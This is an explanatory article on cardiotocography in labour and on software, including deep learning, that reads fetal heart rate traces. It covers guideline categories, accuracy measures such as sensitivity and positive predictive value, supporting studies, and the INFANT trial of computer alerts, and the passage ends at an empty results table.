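# Deep learning for reading fetal heart rate traces in labour: accuracy, false alarms and safe use

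## Fetal heart rate monitoring and how its accuracy is measured

Cardiotocography (CTG) is the continuous recording of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Midwives and doctors use the recording, or trace, to judge whether the baby is getting enough oxygen during labour, and have done so since CTG machines went on sale in the late 1960s. American hospitals call the technique electronic fetal monitoring. Nearly 90% of women in labour in the United States have it, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the current guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

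Fetal heart rate traces are hard to read. Experienced clinicians often disagree about the same trace, and many worrying traces come from babies who are born in good condition. Engineers have therefore written software to read them, and in recent years have turned to deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns to read traces from past recordings. How well such a program works depends on what the trace can show and on how its designers defined a baby in trouble.

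### What the machine records

A Doppler ultrasound transducer, usually placed on the mother's abdomen, picks up the movement of the baby's heart. The monitor compares successive stretches of this signal to estimate the time between beats, so the heart rate on the trace is an approximation. In the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO) guideline, *FIGO consensus guidelines on intrapartum fetal monitoring*, Ayres-de-Campos, Spong and Chandraharan (2015) consider this approximation accurate enough for analysis. However, ultrasound can lose the signal or pick up the mother's heart instead.

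The alternative is a scalp electrode, a small spiral wire that a clinician attaches to the baby's head once the waters have broken. It detects the electrical signal of each heartbeat and measures the time between beats directly, so the reading is more exact. However, it carries a small risk of scalp injury and can't be used when the mother has certain infections.

The second abdominal sensor, the tocodynamometer, detects the tightening of the abdominal wall. It shows how often contractions come, but Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues warn that it does not reliably measure their strength or length. A pressure catheter inside the uterus does, but they advise against using one routinely. Software that works from an ordinary trace therefore has a fairly good heart rate signal but only a rough record of contractions.

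### Why contractions reduce the oxygen supply

All of the baby's oxygen comes through the placenta. A contraction squeezes the mother's blood vessels that run through the muscle of the uterus, and may also squeeze the umbilical cord. The baby's oxygen level falls, then recovers in the gap before the next contraction. The physiology chapter of FIGO's guidelines (2024) puts the recovery time at up to 90 seconds in spontaneous labour and an average of 138 seconds with oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. A contraction lasts at least 45 seconds, so five in ten minutes leave an average gap of at most 75 seconds, and the baby may start each contraction with less oxygen than the one before.

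Almost every baby is somewhat short of oxygen at some point in labour, and most cope. Two kinds of acid can build up in the blood. When carbon dioxide cannot escape across the placenta, it forms carbonic acid, which clears quickly once blood flow returns and has no known link to injury on its own. When tissues lack oxygen, cells switch to a process that yields a nineteenth as much energy and produces lactic acid, which crosses the placenta very slowly. Substances in the blood neutralise lactic acid until they run low. The base deficit measures how depleted they are, in millimoles per litre. The build-up of lactic acid, called metabolic acidaemia, injures tissue if it lasts long enough.

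The heart rate reflects all this indirectly, because the baby's brain adjusts it in response to blood pressure and oxygen. Pressure on the cord raises the baby's blood pressure, which triggers an abrupt slowing of the heart. Low oxygen typically slows it more gradually, through a different reflex. The shape of a dip in the heart rate is therefore important in the guidelines.

### What readers look for

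The baseline is the average fetal heart rate over about ten minutes, excluding temporary rises and falls, and is normally 110 to 160 beats per minute. Variability is the size of the constant fluctuations around the baseline, normally about 5 to 25 beats per minute. Low variability can be a sign of oxygen shortage, but sleep, infection and opioid drugs also lower it. An acceleration is a rise of about 15 beats per minute for at least 15 seconds. Most accelerations accompany movement and are a good sign, but their absence in labour is little cause for concern if the rest of the trace is normal.

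A deceleration is a temporary fall in the baby's heart rate of about 15 beats per minute for at least 15 seconds. Early decelerations are shallow and mirror the contraction, reaching their lowest point at its peak. Doctors attribute them to pressure on the baby's head and regard them as harmless. Variable decelerations reach their lowest point in under 30 seconds, recover fast and differ from one to the next. They are the most common kind, usually come from pressure on the cord, and seldom indicate serious oxygen shortage unless they grow long or lose their normal variability. Late decelerations fall gradually, reach their lowest point after the peak of the contraction and recover after it has ended. They suggest low oxygen. A prolonged deceleration lasts at least two minutes by ACOG's definition and more than three by FIGO's. Readers also count contractions, and more than five in ten minutes,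 averaged over half an hour, is called tachysystole.

### From features to categories

Guidelines combine these features into three levels of concern. The American scheme comes from the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), the international one from FIGO, and the British one from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Under the NICE scheme, clinicians first rate contractions, baseline, variability and decelerations separately as white, amber or red.

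| Scheme | Least concern | Middle | Most concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICHD | Category I: normal baseline and variability, no late or variable decelerations | Category II: everything else | Category III: no variability, plus recurrent late or variable decelerations or a baseline below 110; or a smooth, wave-like (sinusoidal) pattern |
| FIGO | Normal: normal baseline and variability, no repetitive decelerations | Suspicious: at least one feature not normal, none pathological | Pathological: for example a baseline below 100, lasting loss of variability, repetitive late decelerations for over 30 minutes, or one deceleration of over 5 minutes |
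| NICE | Normal: all four features white | Suspicious: one amber | Pathological: one red, or two or more amber |

The schemes can classify the same trace differently. In the United States, a trace with normal variability and late decelerations after every contraction is Category II, a group that also includes many harmless traces. FIGO classes it as pathological once the pattern has lasted more than half an hour. NICE classes it as pathological immediately, but this has been unambiguous only since November 2025. NICE then removed late decelerations from the amber list because of their link with oxygen shortage, according to its *Update information* (2022). There are many smaller differences too. For example, exactly five contractions in ten minutes is amber under NICE but normal under NICHD.

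Clinicians respond to the three groups in broadly similar ways everywhere. If the trace is normal, they give routine care. If it is in the middle group, they keep watching and look for a cause they can reverse. They turn the mother on her side, reduce or stop oxytocin, or treat low blood pressure. If the trace is in the top group, they take the same measures immediately and, if it does not improve, deliver the baby quickly, by caesarean or with instruments. Some details differ. ACOG lists amnioinfusion (running fluid into the uterus to take pressure off the cord) among its remedies, but NICE tells staff not to offer it for this purpose.

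Category III makes up less than 1% of American traces, so the hard decisions fall in Category II, where ACOG sets no limit on how long to wait. Software could help most with this large, uncertain group.

### Three kinds of software

The oldest approach is to turn a guideline into code. A rule-based program estimates the baseline, finds each dip, measures how far it lags behind the contraction and applies the thresholds. Varisco, Steyde and colleagues (2026) name SisPorto and INFANT among the commercial systems developed from the guidelines in *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia*. Fatigue doesn't affect such a program, and a midwife can trace an alert back to the rule behind it. But it uses thresholds that committees settled largely by expert agreement, and calculating more precisely doesn't correct a poorly chosen threshold.

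A second kind of program still measures a fixed list of features, such as the number and depth of decelerations or the variability from beat to beat, but uses a statistical model to weight them. Designers fit the model to past births with known outcomes to find the weights that best separate the affected babies from the rest. If the warning sign is something not on the list, such as how the shape of successive decelerations changes over an hour, the model cannot use it.

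Deep networks take the heart rate signal itself as input, usually with the contraction signal, instead of a list of features extracted from it. In the Google Research report *Predicting fetal well-being from cardiotocography signals using AI*, Asiedu and Young-Lin (2024) attribute this shift to the information lost in feature extraction. Their input is not strictly raw, since their pipeline first fills gaps in the trace and smooths it.

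Their design is a convolutional network. To such a network a trace is a long row of numbers. A filter is a short row of weights that the network slides along the trace; at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results:

$$y_t = b + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k\, x_{t+k}$$

Here $x$ is the heart rate, $w$ the $K$ weights of the filter and $b$ a constant. The output $y_t$ is large wherever the trace has the shape that the weights describe, such as a steep fall, no matter when in labour it occurs. Each layer has many filters. The second layer applies its own filters to the outputs of the first, so it responds to longer and more complicated patterns, and the last layer produces a single score. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many passes through the recordings to bring the scores closer to the known outcomes. In the Google model,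 a further filtering step combines the heart rate with the contractions so that the network can detect their relative timing. The model performed best with both signals.

Deep learning needs a lot of data. Asiedu and Young-Lin had 552 recordings from one Czech hospital and kept 56 for testing. To get more out of the rest, they first trained the network on earlier segments of labour and then tuned it on the final 30 minutes.

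### What to check the output against

Clinicians used to speak loosely of "fetal distress", but researchers need something they can measure, called the reference standard. There are three main candidates. The choice is especially important for the second and third kinds of software, because the same standard is usually used both to train the software and to test it.

A program's output can be compared with an expert's reading of the trace. Such readings are easy to get for every recording, including those where nobody took a blood sample. But experts disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, especially about decelerations, variability and whether a trace is suspicious or pathological. They are also prone to hindsight bias. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues point to evidence that reviewers judge a trace more abnormal when they know the baby did badly. Even perfect agreement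 with experts shows only that a program can reproduce their readings, including their mistakes.

Testing blood from the umbilical artery just after birth is a more objective measure. A lower pH means more acidic blood, and the base deficit helps to distinguish acidity caused by lactic acid from acidity caused by a temporary build-up of carbon dioxide. FIGO defines metabolic acidosis as a pH below 7.00 with a base deficit above 12, and notes that short-term problems in newborns already become more common at a pH below 7.05 with a base deficit above 10. However, staff sometimes sample the vein by mistake, and analysers from different makers calculate base deficit differently.

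Cord blood also shows the baby's condition at birth, after any steps staff took to help. If a midwife spots late decelerations and the baby is delivered by caesarean before much acid has built up, the pH will be normal. If a program later flags the same trace, its warning will be counted as a false alarm, even though it may have been right.

Researchers also use very different pH cut-offs to decide which babies count as affected. Andersson, Klingenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Umbilical Cord pH Levels and Neonatal Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 340,431 babies born at term in Denmark, where hospitals aim to measure cord pH at every birth. The pH was below 7.00 in 0.5% of them, below 7.10 in 4.0% and below 7.20 in 25.5%. The Google researchers used a cut-off of 7.20, which would label a quarter of these babies abnormal. Varisco and colleagues cite a review that puts only 7–9% of babies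 below 7.20, so the base rate, the share of babies affected, is uncertain until it is measured locally. They also observe that some researchers pick thresholds such as 7.15 because these give enough positive cases to train a model, though they have little clinical meaning.

The third candidate is the baby's condition, which is what parents and doctors care about. The quickest measure is the Apgar score, a rating from 0 to 10 that staff give minutes after birth. It is partly subjective, and prematurity, infection or drugs given to the mother can lower it. Neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in the first days of life, is far more serious, but oxygen shortage in labour is only one of its causes. Cerebral palsy is an even less direct measure, since FIGO attributes only 10–20% of cases in developed countries to birth asphyxia. If a study counts every such child as a case,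 it will include many whose injury did not affect the trace, and any program will seem to miss them.

Severe outcomes are also rare. *Incidence of encephalopathy and comorbidity in infants with perinatal asphyxia* (Vega-del-Val, Arnaez and colleagues, 2024) found that about one baby in 1,000 at a Spanish teaching hospital had moderate or severe encephalopathy from oxygen shortage. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 births a year would need twenty years to collect 100 cases, which is largely why so many researchers settle for pH.

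Acidaemia is an imperfect stand-in for harm, because most babies who have it do well, even when it is severe. Of the 117 Spanish babies with an arterial pH of 7.00 or below, 99 had no encephalopathy, nine had a mild form and nine a moderate or severe one. In Denmark, 171 of the 1,743 babies below 7.00 (9.8%) died, had seizures or needed major treatment such as mechanical ventilation. Severe acidaemia is still a danger sign, because that risk is more than forty times the risk for babies at 7.20 or above.

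It is harder to estimate how often pH is normal in babies harmed by a lack of oxygen. Among the 1,107 Danish babies who had one of those severe outcomes and a pH reading, 576 (52%) had a pH of 7.20 or higher, which is not acidaemic by even the loosest definition. But babies need ventilators for many reasons, and a good number of these cases probably had nothing to do with oxygen in labour. Therapeutic hypothermia, which cools a baby to limit brain damage after oxygen shortage, is a narrower marker. Of the 223 cooled babies with a reading, 42 (19%) were at 7.20 or above and 115 (52%) were below 7.00. Even these figures somewhat overstate how well pH identifies affected babies, because doctors use a pH below 7.00 as one of the criteria for cooling.

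Vega-del-Val and colleagues found no moderate or severe encephalopathy among 176 babies with a pH between 7.01 and 7.10, and suggest 7.00 as a safe cut-off for close observation after birth. The group is too small to settle whether that cut-off is safe, because at the Danish rate for cooling just above 7.00, 176 babies would include fewer than one who was cooled, on average.

Missing pH readings also introduce bias. About 6% of Danish babies had no recorded pH, but among those who died the figure was 19%. A data set that includes only babies with a cord pH will therefore tend to disproportionately exclude the cases a warning system is meant to detect.

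### Counting missed cases and false alarms

Once a study has set its reference standard, every baby falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the baby was affected and whether the program flagged it. Sensitivity is the share of affected babies that the program flags; the rest are missed cases. Specificity is the share of unaffected babies that it does not flag; the rest are false alarms.

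A midwife looking at an alert needs a different number. She wants to know how likely it is that this flagged baby is in trouble, and that is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the base rate as well as on the program. Write $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $p$ for the base rate. Correct alerts then make up a share $Se \times p$ of all babies, and false alarms a share $(1-Sp)(1-p)$, so

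$$PPV = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

When the outcome is rare, $1-p$ is close to 1, so false alarms come from a very large group and can outnumber correct alerts even when specificity looks high. A PPV from a study with an unusually large share of acidaemic babies therefore will not apply to an ordinary ward.

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged babies who are in fact unaffected:

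$$NPV = \frac{Sp\,(1-p)}{Sp\,(1-p) + (1-Se)\,p}$$

It is almost always high for rare outcomes, so it is of little use for judging a program. A program that never raised an alert would reach 99.5% for a pH below 7.00 in the Danish population.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the program raises an alert. A lower operating point catches more affected babies but also flags more healthy ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all possible operating points. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen affected baby scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing models on the same data, but a ward uses only one operating point at a time. The model that Asiedu and Young-Lin describe had an AUC of 0.68 for a combined outcome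 of a pH below 7.20 or a low Apgar score at one minute. At the operating point that gave 90% specificity, its sensitivity was 27%, so it missed nearly three-quarters of the affected babies. The test set had only 56 babies, which makes this estimate very imprecise.

A model is well calibrated if its risk estimates match how often the outcome occurs. Of all the babies given a 10% risk, about one in ten should turn out to be affected. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every risk estimate, so that 5% becomes 10% and 20% becomes 40%, leaves the AUC unchanged. Poor calibration is a particular problem when designers train a model on data with extra acidaemic babies to make learning easier. Unless they correct for the true base rate, the model will tend to overstate the risk to babies on an ordinary ward.

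## How well guidelines and experts detect acidaemia

A program's sensitivity and specificity are hard to judge without the same figures for the people it is supposed to help. Most studies of human reading test the guidelines by having a small team apply each one to stored traces and count how many acidaemic babies it identifies. The results show how well careful readers can detect acidaemia from a trace, but a tired midwife looking after two women at once may well do worse.

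### The Skåne comparison

Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia*, compared three guidelines and their own new template on 1,092 births in Skåne, southern Sweden. This was a case-control study, so the researchers selected affected and unaffected babies separately and chose how many of each to include. The 364 affected babies had a cord pH below 7.05, or below 7.10 if delivered by caesarean in the first stage of labour, before the cervix was fully open. The threshold is higher for that group because pH normally falls in the second stage, so a pH of 7.08 before then suggests a baby with little reserve. For each affected baby, the controls were the next two babies born at the same hospital with a pH of at least 7.15 and an Apgar score of at least 9 at five and ten minutes.

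Two of the researchers independently read an hour of each trace, usually the final hour before birth. They knew the stage of labour but not the baby's outcome. A third reader, and sometimes a fourth, settled disagreements by majority.

The team built its template from the features that best separated the two groups. Variability was absent for at least five minutes in 13.7% of acidaemic babies and 0.5% of controls. Repetitive late decelerations lasted more than 20 minutes in 20.9% of acidaemic babies and 1.4% of controls. These are strong warning signs, but most acidaemic babies showed neither. A heart rate below its baseline for at least half of a 30-minute period was more useful, though current guidelines don't include it. It occurred in 62% of acidaemic babies and 11% of controls, and by itself it detected more acidaemic babies than all of FIGO's pathological criteria together. The simpler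 version of the template classifies a trace as pathological if it shows any one of the listed signs. A version with extra, weaker criteria did no better.

| Template ("pathological" counts as an alert) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acidaemic babies missed (of 364) | Controls flagged (of 728) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGO 2015 | 50.8% | 92.6% | 179 | 54 |
| Swedish 2017 | 57.1% | 91.2% | 156 | 64 |
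| NICE 2022 | 87.4% | 70.6% | 46 | 214 |
| New template, simpler version | 86.3% | 77.9% | 50 | 161 |

FIGO missed half of the acidaemic babies, including 45 of the 104 with a pH below 7.00. Counting its middle category as an alert raises sensitivity to 93% but lowers specificity to 36%. NICE detected far more of the acidaemic babies than FIGO but flagged four times as many controls. The new template matched NICE's sensitivity with fewer false alarms. However, its designers chose the criteria using the same births they tested it on, which tends to overstate a template's accuracy, and they say it needs testing on new data before anyone considers using it.

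The design probably makes all four templates look better than they would on a ward. It excludes most babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.15, whose traces are likely to be among the hardest to classify. The readers also concentrated on the final hour, when there is least time to act. Fogelberg and colleagues note that the below-baseline pattern is not typical of babies in trouble before the second stage. They also cite two earlier studies that found even lower sensitivities for FIGO, 24% and 44%. Fewer studies have measured clinicians' performance directly, but the DeepCTG experiment included doctors and midwives reading without computer help, and an Oxford team compared its software with clinical practice.

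### Why the Skåne sample gives no PPV

The new template flagged 475 babies in the Skåne sample, of whom 314 (66%) were acidaemic. This 66% is not the template's positive predictive value, because the researchers took two controls for each case, which made a third of the sample acidaemic. With ten controls per case, the figure would have been 28%. Fogelberg and colleagues therefore give no predictive values.

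Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the number of controls, so they can be combined with a realistic base rate to estimate PPV. The Danish rates were 0.5% below pH 7.00 and 4.0% below 7.10, so 2% is a reasonable guess for Skåne's mixed definition. At that rate, 200 of 10,000 babies would be acidaemic. The new template would flag 173 of them and about 2,170 other babies, a PPV of 7%. FIGO would flag 102 acidaemic babies and about 730 others (PPV 12%), and NICE would flag 175 and about 2,880 (PPV 6%).

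A hospital that moved from FIGO to NICE would therefore find 73 more acidaemic babies and raise about 2,150 more false alarms, or roughly 30 for each extra baby found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how staff respond to an alert. Fogelberg and colleagues prioritise sensitivity because a pathological trace need not lead straight to surgery. Staff can first try the usual remedies, ask a senior colleague or test blood from the baby's scalp. If they operate instead, 30 false alarms for each extra baby found is a serious drawback.

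### A cohort of ordinary births

A cohort study avoids the problem by including everyone. In *A prospective cohort study of fetal heart rate monitoring*, Cahill, Tuuli and colleagues (2018) enrolled 8,580 consecutive women in labour at term, each with a single baby lying head down. Readers classified the last two hours of each trace in ten-minute pieces, using the NICHD categories and other features. In all, 149 babies (1.7%) had a pH of 7.10 or below.

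A trace that stayed in Category I was associated with a normal pH, and ten minutes in Category III was associated with acidaemia. The best single predictor was total deceleration area, which sums the depth and length of every dip into one measure (AUC 0.76, 95% CI 0.72 to 0.80). Unlike the categories, it does not require the reader to classify dips as late or variable.

*Bayes Theorem and Protopathic Bias* (2020) gives PPVs calculated from this cohort's results. A trace that was always Category II had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 50% for acidaemia, which gives a PPV of 2.3%. This is close to the 1.7% rate of acidaemia among all the babies, so knowing that a trace was Category II was of almost no help to the clinician. A combination of deceleration area, a fast baseline and variability did better, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 79%, but its PPV was only 4.9%. It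 would identify about 96 of the 149 acidaemic babies, but also flag about 1,800 babies without acidaemia.

Cahill and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that five caesareans could prevent one case of acidaemia once deceleration area passes their threshold. That would require at least one in five babies above the threshold to be acidaemic, whereas a PPV of 4.9% means about one in twenty are. The estimate must rest on a stricter threshold or a different calculation, and 4.9% is the safer guide to how likely acidaemia is after an alert on a ward.

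A Category III trace, by contrast, is usually a sign of real danger. In *Three-Tiered Fetal Heart Rate Interpretation System and Adverse Neonatal and Maternal Outcomes*, Zullo, Di Mascio and colleagues (2024) pooled three studies covering 47,648 births. The pH was below 7.00 in 31% of babies with a Category III trace, 0.24% of those in Category II and 0.01% of those in Category I. The Category III figure is based on few babies, because the largest study contributed none. Most acidaemic babies never have a Category III trace. In one of the earlier comparisons that Fogelberg and colleagues cite, Category III identified only 15% of babies with a pH below 7.10.

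### How far readers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each category. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

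Using the new template, the two main readers in Skåne agreed on whether a trace was pathological in 87.3% of cases. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa was 0.74, which is conventionally called substantial. Agreement on most individual features was moderate to substantial. It was only fair for excessive variability, perhaps because the definition does not specify whether the fluctuations must stay above 25 beats per minute for the whole ten minutes or can keep returning to that level.

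The agreement between the two Skåne readers is probably close to the best that humans can achieve, because they belonged to one research team, had worked with the same definitions and had only two answers to choose from. ACOG describes agreement between readers in ordinary use as poor, and also describes readers as agreeing poorly with themselves when they see a trace a second time. Varisco and colleagues report low agreement even on whether a trace is reassuring. Neither source gives a kappa for these findings, so they can't be compared directly with the Skåne figure.

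Disagreement also makes a guideline's accuracy harder to interpret. The sensitivities in the table come from a panel that settled disagreements by vote, but on a ward the result depends partly on who is on duty.

### Trials against intermittent listening

Accuracy matters because it should lead to healthier babies, but only randomised trials can test that directly. The alternative to continuous CTG is intermittent auscultation, in which a midwife listens to the baby's heart at set intervals, typically every 15 minutes, then every five minutes in the second stage of labour. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the trials comparing the two for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In its results, a risk ratio below 1 favours CTG.

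| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Per 1,000 births, listening | Per 1,000 births, continuous CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) | 3 | 1 |
| Death around birth | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) | 3 | 3 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) | 3 | 4 |
| Caesarean | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) | 36 | 59 |
| Birth with instruments | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) | 102 | 118 |

For every 1,000 women, continuous CTG led to about 23 more caesareans, 16 more instrumental births and one or two fewer babies with seizures. The trials found no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy, but they don't rule one out. Even with 33,513 births, the result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 41% fall to a 23% rise. Only two trials measured cerebral palsy. Two measured acidaemia at birth, but their result was too imprecise to be useful.

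The trials are also old, mostly from before 1994, and one from 1985, with almost 13,000 women, dominates the results. Every woman in that trial had one-to-one care throughout labour, so the midwives who listened at intervals worked in conditions that many wards can't offer. Caesareans were far rarer then. Alfirevic and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate quality for seizures and low quality for deaths, cerebral palsy and caesareans.

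Newer analyses also find more caesareans with CTG, but whether it prevents deaths remains uncertain. ACOG cites a 2021 meta-analysis of 33 trials in which intermittent listening reduced emergency caesareans by 17% compared with CTG. It also cites a study of 1.7 million American births in which babies monitored electronically were less likely to die soon after birth. That study did not randomly assign women to a monitoring method, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

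A shorter CTG recording, taken for about 20 minutes on arrival in labour, has had less effect, good or bad. *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies* (Tome, Lovers and colleagues, 2025) pooled five trials with 16,341 low-risk women. The recording made continuous monitoring afterwards 23% more likely, but the babies did no better. Caesareans rose by 9%, which could have been chance. None of the trials was large enough to detect a change in rare, severe outcomes.

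### Is the signal or the reader at fault?

Some researchers conclude that the heart rate does not carry enough information. A trace shows how a baby responds to stress but only hints at how much reserve the baby has left. *Deceleration area, capacity and hypotension*, a study of fetal sheep, builds on the finding that low blood pressure is the strongest predictor of brain injury in experiments, and CTG does not measure blood pressure. Traces are worst at predicting lasting harm. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a study of cerebral palsy in which as many as 99.8% of warnings were false, even when the trace had multiple late decelerations or reduced variability. On this view, a better reader can miss fewer cases by raising more false alarms, but can't reduce both by much. *Bayes Theorem and Protopathic Bias* therefore ends by calling for a way to measure the baby's pH during labour without drawing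 blood.

The low PPVs behind this argument are hard to interpret because doctors act on worrying traces, and a normal pH may be the result of a timely caesarean. *Bayes Theorem and Protopathic Bias* warns against crediting the surgery, because with a PPV under 5% the caesarean probably made no difference in more than nine cases out of ten. This reasoning is circular, since every baby rescued in time counts as a false alarm, which lowers the PPV. The fall in seizures in the trials suggests that staff do rescue some babies, but cohort data can't show how many.

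Others reply that the signal contains more information than current guidelines use. The Skåne results give this some support, since a single measure of time spent below the baseline did better than FIGO's whole list at finding acidaemic babies. ACOG describes a case-control study with only 24 acidaemic babies. An American scheme with five colour-coded levels put 79% of them in its two most worrying groups, whereas only 12% had a Category III trace. In both comparisons, part of the gain comes from using a more sensitive rule, which flags more traces.

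International experts set out a more ambitious approach, physiology-based reading, in consensus guidelines in 2018 and 2024. The reader tries to work out what kind of oxygen shortage the baby has, how the baby is compensating and whether that compensation is starting to fail, rather than matching the trace to a list of thresholds. According to Varisco and colleagues, maternity units in several countries have adopted the approach. In one comparison cited by Fogelberg and colleagues, an earlier physiological guideline detected 79% of babies with a pH below 7.10, against 24% for FIGO and 39% for the 2017 version of NICE. Without the matching specificity, the higher figure could reflect better reading or simply more alarms.

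An Italian study called PHYSGUIDE should give a fairer test. It aims to recruit 2,500 first-time mothers by November 2028, according to its trial registry entry, *A comparison of physiology-based interpretation of the fetal heart rate patterns* (ISRCTN, 2026). Readers who don't know the outcome will score every trace by both methods, in random order and at least 15 weeks apart so that they don't recognise it. The study will compare how well each method predicts a combined outcome that includes a low Apgar score, acidaemia with a pH below 7.05, encephalopathy, admission to intensive care and death. This outcome also includes problems such as low blood sugar, which may have little to do with oxygen in labour and could make the comparison less clear. Staff will manage each labour according to local practice, so the study can show which method predicts the combined outcome better, but not whether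 babies do better when clinicians use that method.

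## The INFANT trial of computer alerts in labour

*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) found that computer alerts made no difference to how the babies did. The trial tested whether software that reads every trace in the same way would help, since clinicians may misread traces when they are tired, busy or inexperienced. It ran from January 2010 to August 2013 in 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland, with 47,062 women in labour. Half had an ordinary CTG, and half had a CTG with software that raised coloured alerts when the trace looked abnormal.

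The software, also called INFANT, measured features of the trace and applied rules to them, so the trial did not test deep learning. The trial is still relevant because any program can help a baby only if staff act differently because of it, and no other trial has examined how staff respond on this scale. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a review of monitoring methods, describes INFANT as the largest randomised trial of electronic fetal monitoring to date.

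### Why the software looked promising

The case for the software began with evidence that staff were slow to notice abnormal traces. The trial's protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), describes a study of 38 babies born severely short of oxygen and 120 controls. The trace was abnormal in 87% of the affected babies and severely abnormal in 61%, compared with 29% and 9% of the controls. Staff took an average of 91 minutes to recognise a moderate abnormality and 128 minutes for a severe one. In an Oxford study, clinicians failed to respond to clear warning signs in half of 62 deaths and a quarter of 141 cases of cerebral palsy, compared with 7% of controls. Brocklehurst estimates from these figures that better care might prevent one death and one case of cerebral palsy in every 4,500 births.

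Nine older trials also gave a hint that CTG could save lives. Investigators attributed 7 deaths to oxygen shortage among 9,398 births with CTG, and 17 among 9,163 births with intermittent listening. However, six of the ten extra deaths came from one trial in Athens, and the largest trial had seven in each group.

Feedback and training appeared to improve care in one study of babies with low Apgar scores. Reviewers initially found substandard care in 74% of cases. The figure fell to 23% after staff began to receive regular feedback, rose to 32% over the next year, and fell to 9% after the hospital made training in reading traces compulsory. Brocklehurst doubted that most hospitals could keep this up. Software would work equally well at night, during the summer holidays and when junior staff were on duty.

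K2 Medical Systems, a company spun off from the University of Plymouth, had developed a program for this purpose. In three studies on stored traces, the Plymouth group found that the program matched expert obstetricians and did better than routine care. In labours that had ended in stillbirth, it would have prompted delivery more than six hours before staff acted and more than two hours before the experts would have. It failed to predict one death, while the experts and the ward staff each failed to predict several. However, the developers ran these studies themselves, and nobody in them had to decide how to respond to an alert while caring for a woman in labour.

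The trial team set out to test the hypothesis that much substandard care results from a failure to identify abnormal heart rate patterns, and that better recognition would therefore reduce both substandard care and poor outcomes. They also hypothesised that better recognition of normal traces would spare some women an unnecessary intervention.

### How the alerts worked

The program ran on Guardian, a bedside computer system from K2 that displays the trace alongside the mother's notes but does not interpret them. INFANT measured the baseline, variability, accelerations, type and timing of decelerations, and pattern of contractions, and checked whether the signal was good enough to use. It then applied its rules to the overall pattern and gave a blue alert for a mild abnormality, yellow for a moderate one and red for a severe one.

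The program did not recommend any action. Its alerts did not factor in how long labour had lasted, how well it was progressing or whether the waters contained meconium (the baby's first stool, which can be a sign of stress). A doctor looking at the same trace would consider all of these before deciding whether to perform a caesarean.

### How the trial worked

Every maternity unit that used Guardian in the two countries took part. Women could join if they were at least 16, were at least 35 weeks pregnant with one baby or twins, and had been advised by their clinicians to have continuous CTG. British guidance recommends intermittent listening for low-risk women, so the women in the trial were at above-average risk. Nearly 60% were having labour induced, and about 60% were having their first baby.

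Guardian randomly assigned each woman to CTG with or without alerts, balancing the two groups within each hospital and for single and twin pregnancies. The team later excluded 1,020 women, mostly because their consent forms were missing or incomplete, which left 46,042 women and 46,614 babies.

The team deliberately let staff know which women had alerts, because it wanted to see how alerts would change behaviour in ordinary use, including whether midwives would leave women alone more often. In the control group, the software analysed the traces without displaying its results, so the researchers could compare what happened after alerts that staff saw with what happened after alerts they did not see.

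Trainers showed staff how to use the software but gave them no extra training in responding to an abnormal trace. British and Irish hospitals already expect staff to have had this training, but Brocklehurst and colleagues note that it is not standardised and that most units do not assess individual competence.

The trial had two main outcomes. One was a poor neonatal outcome, meaning any of the following:

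- stillbirth during labour
- death within 28 days of birth
- moderate or severe encephalopathy, which the team defined as treatment with cooling
- admission to a neonatal unit within 48 hours of birth, for at least 48 hours, with feeding difficulties, breathing problems or encephalopathy, and signs that the baby was already compromised at birth.

The other was a score for the child's development at age two, based on a questionnaire for parents.

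The team tightened the definition of the admission component during the trial. In *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour*, the full report to the funder, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2018) explain that the original definition included many babies whose problems had little to do with oxygen. By November 2012, 529 of 29,233 births had met it, about 18 per 1,000, compared with the roughly 1 per 1,000 the team had expected. Reviewers then scored the discharge summaries for signs of compromise at birth, which cut the 529 cases to 93, and an independent panel of neonatologists made the final classification. Changing an outcome partway through a trial can introduce bias, but the reviewers did not know which group each baby belonged to, so they could not favour either.

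Two of the investigators had a financial interest in K2. Keith Greene founded the company and Christopher Mabey worked for it. The company did not learn which group was which until the data were final, and the result was not in its favour.

### What happened to the babies and mothers

| Outcome | With alerts (23,263 babies) | Without alerts (23,351 babies) | Risk ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
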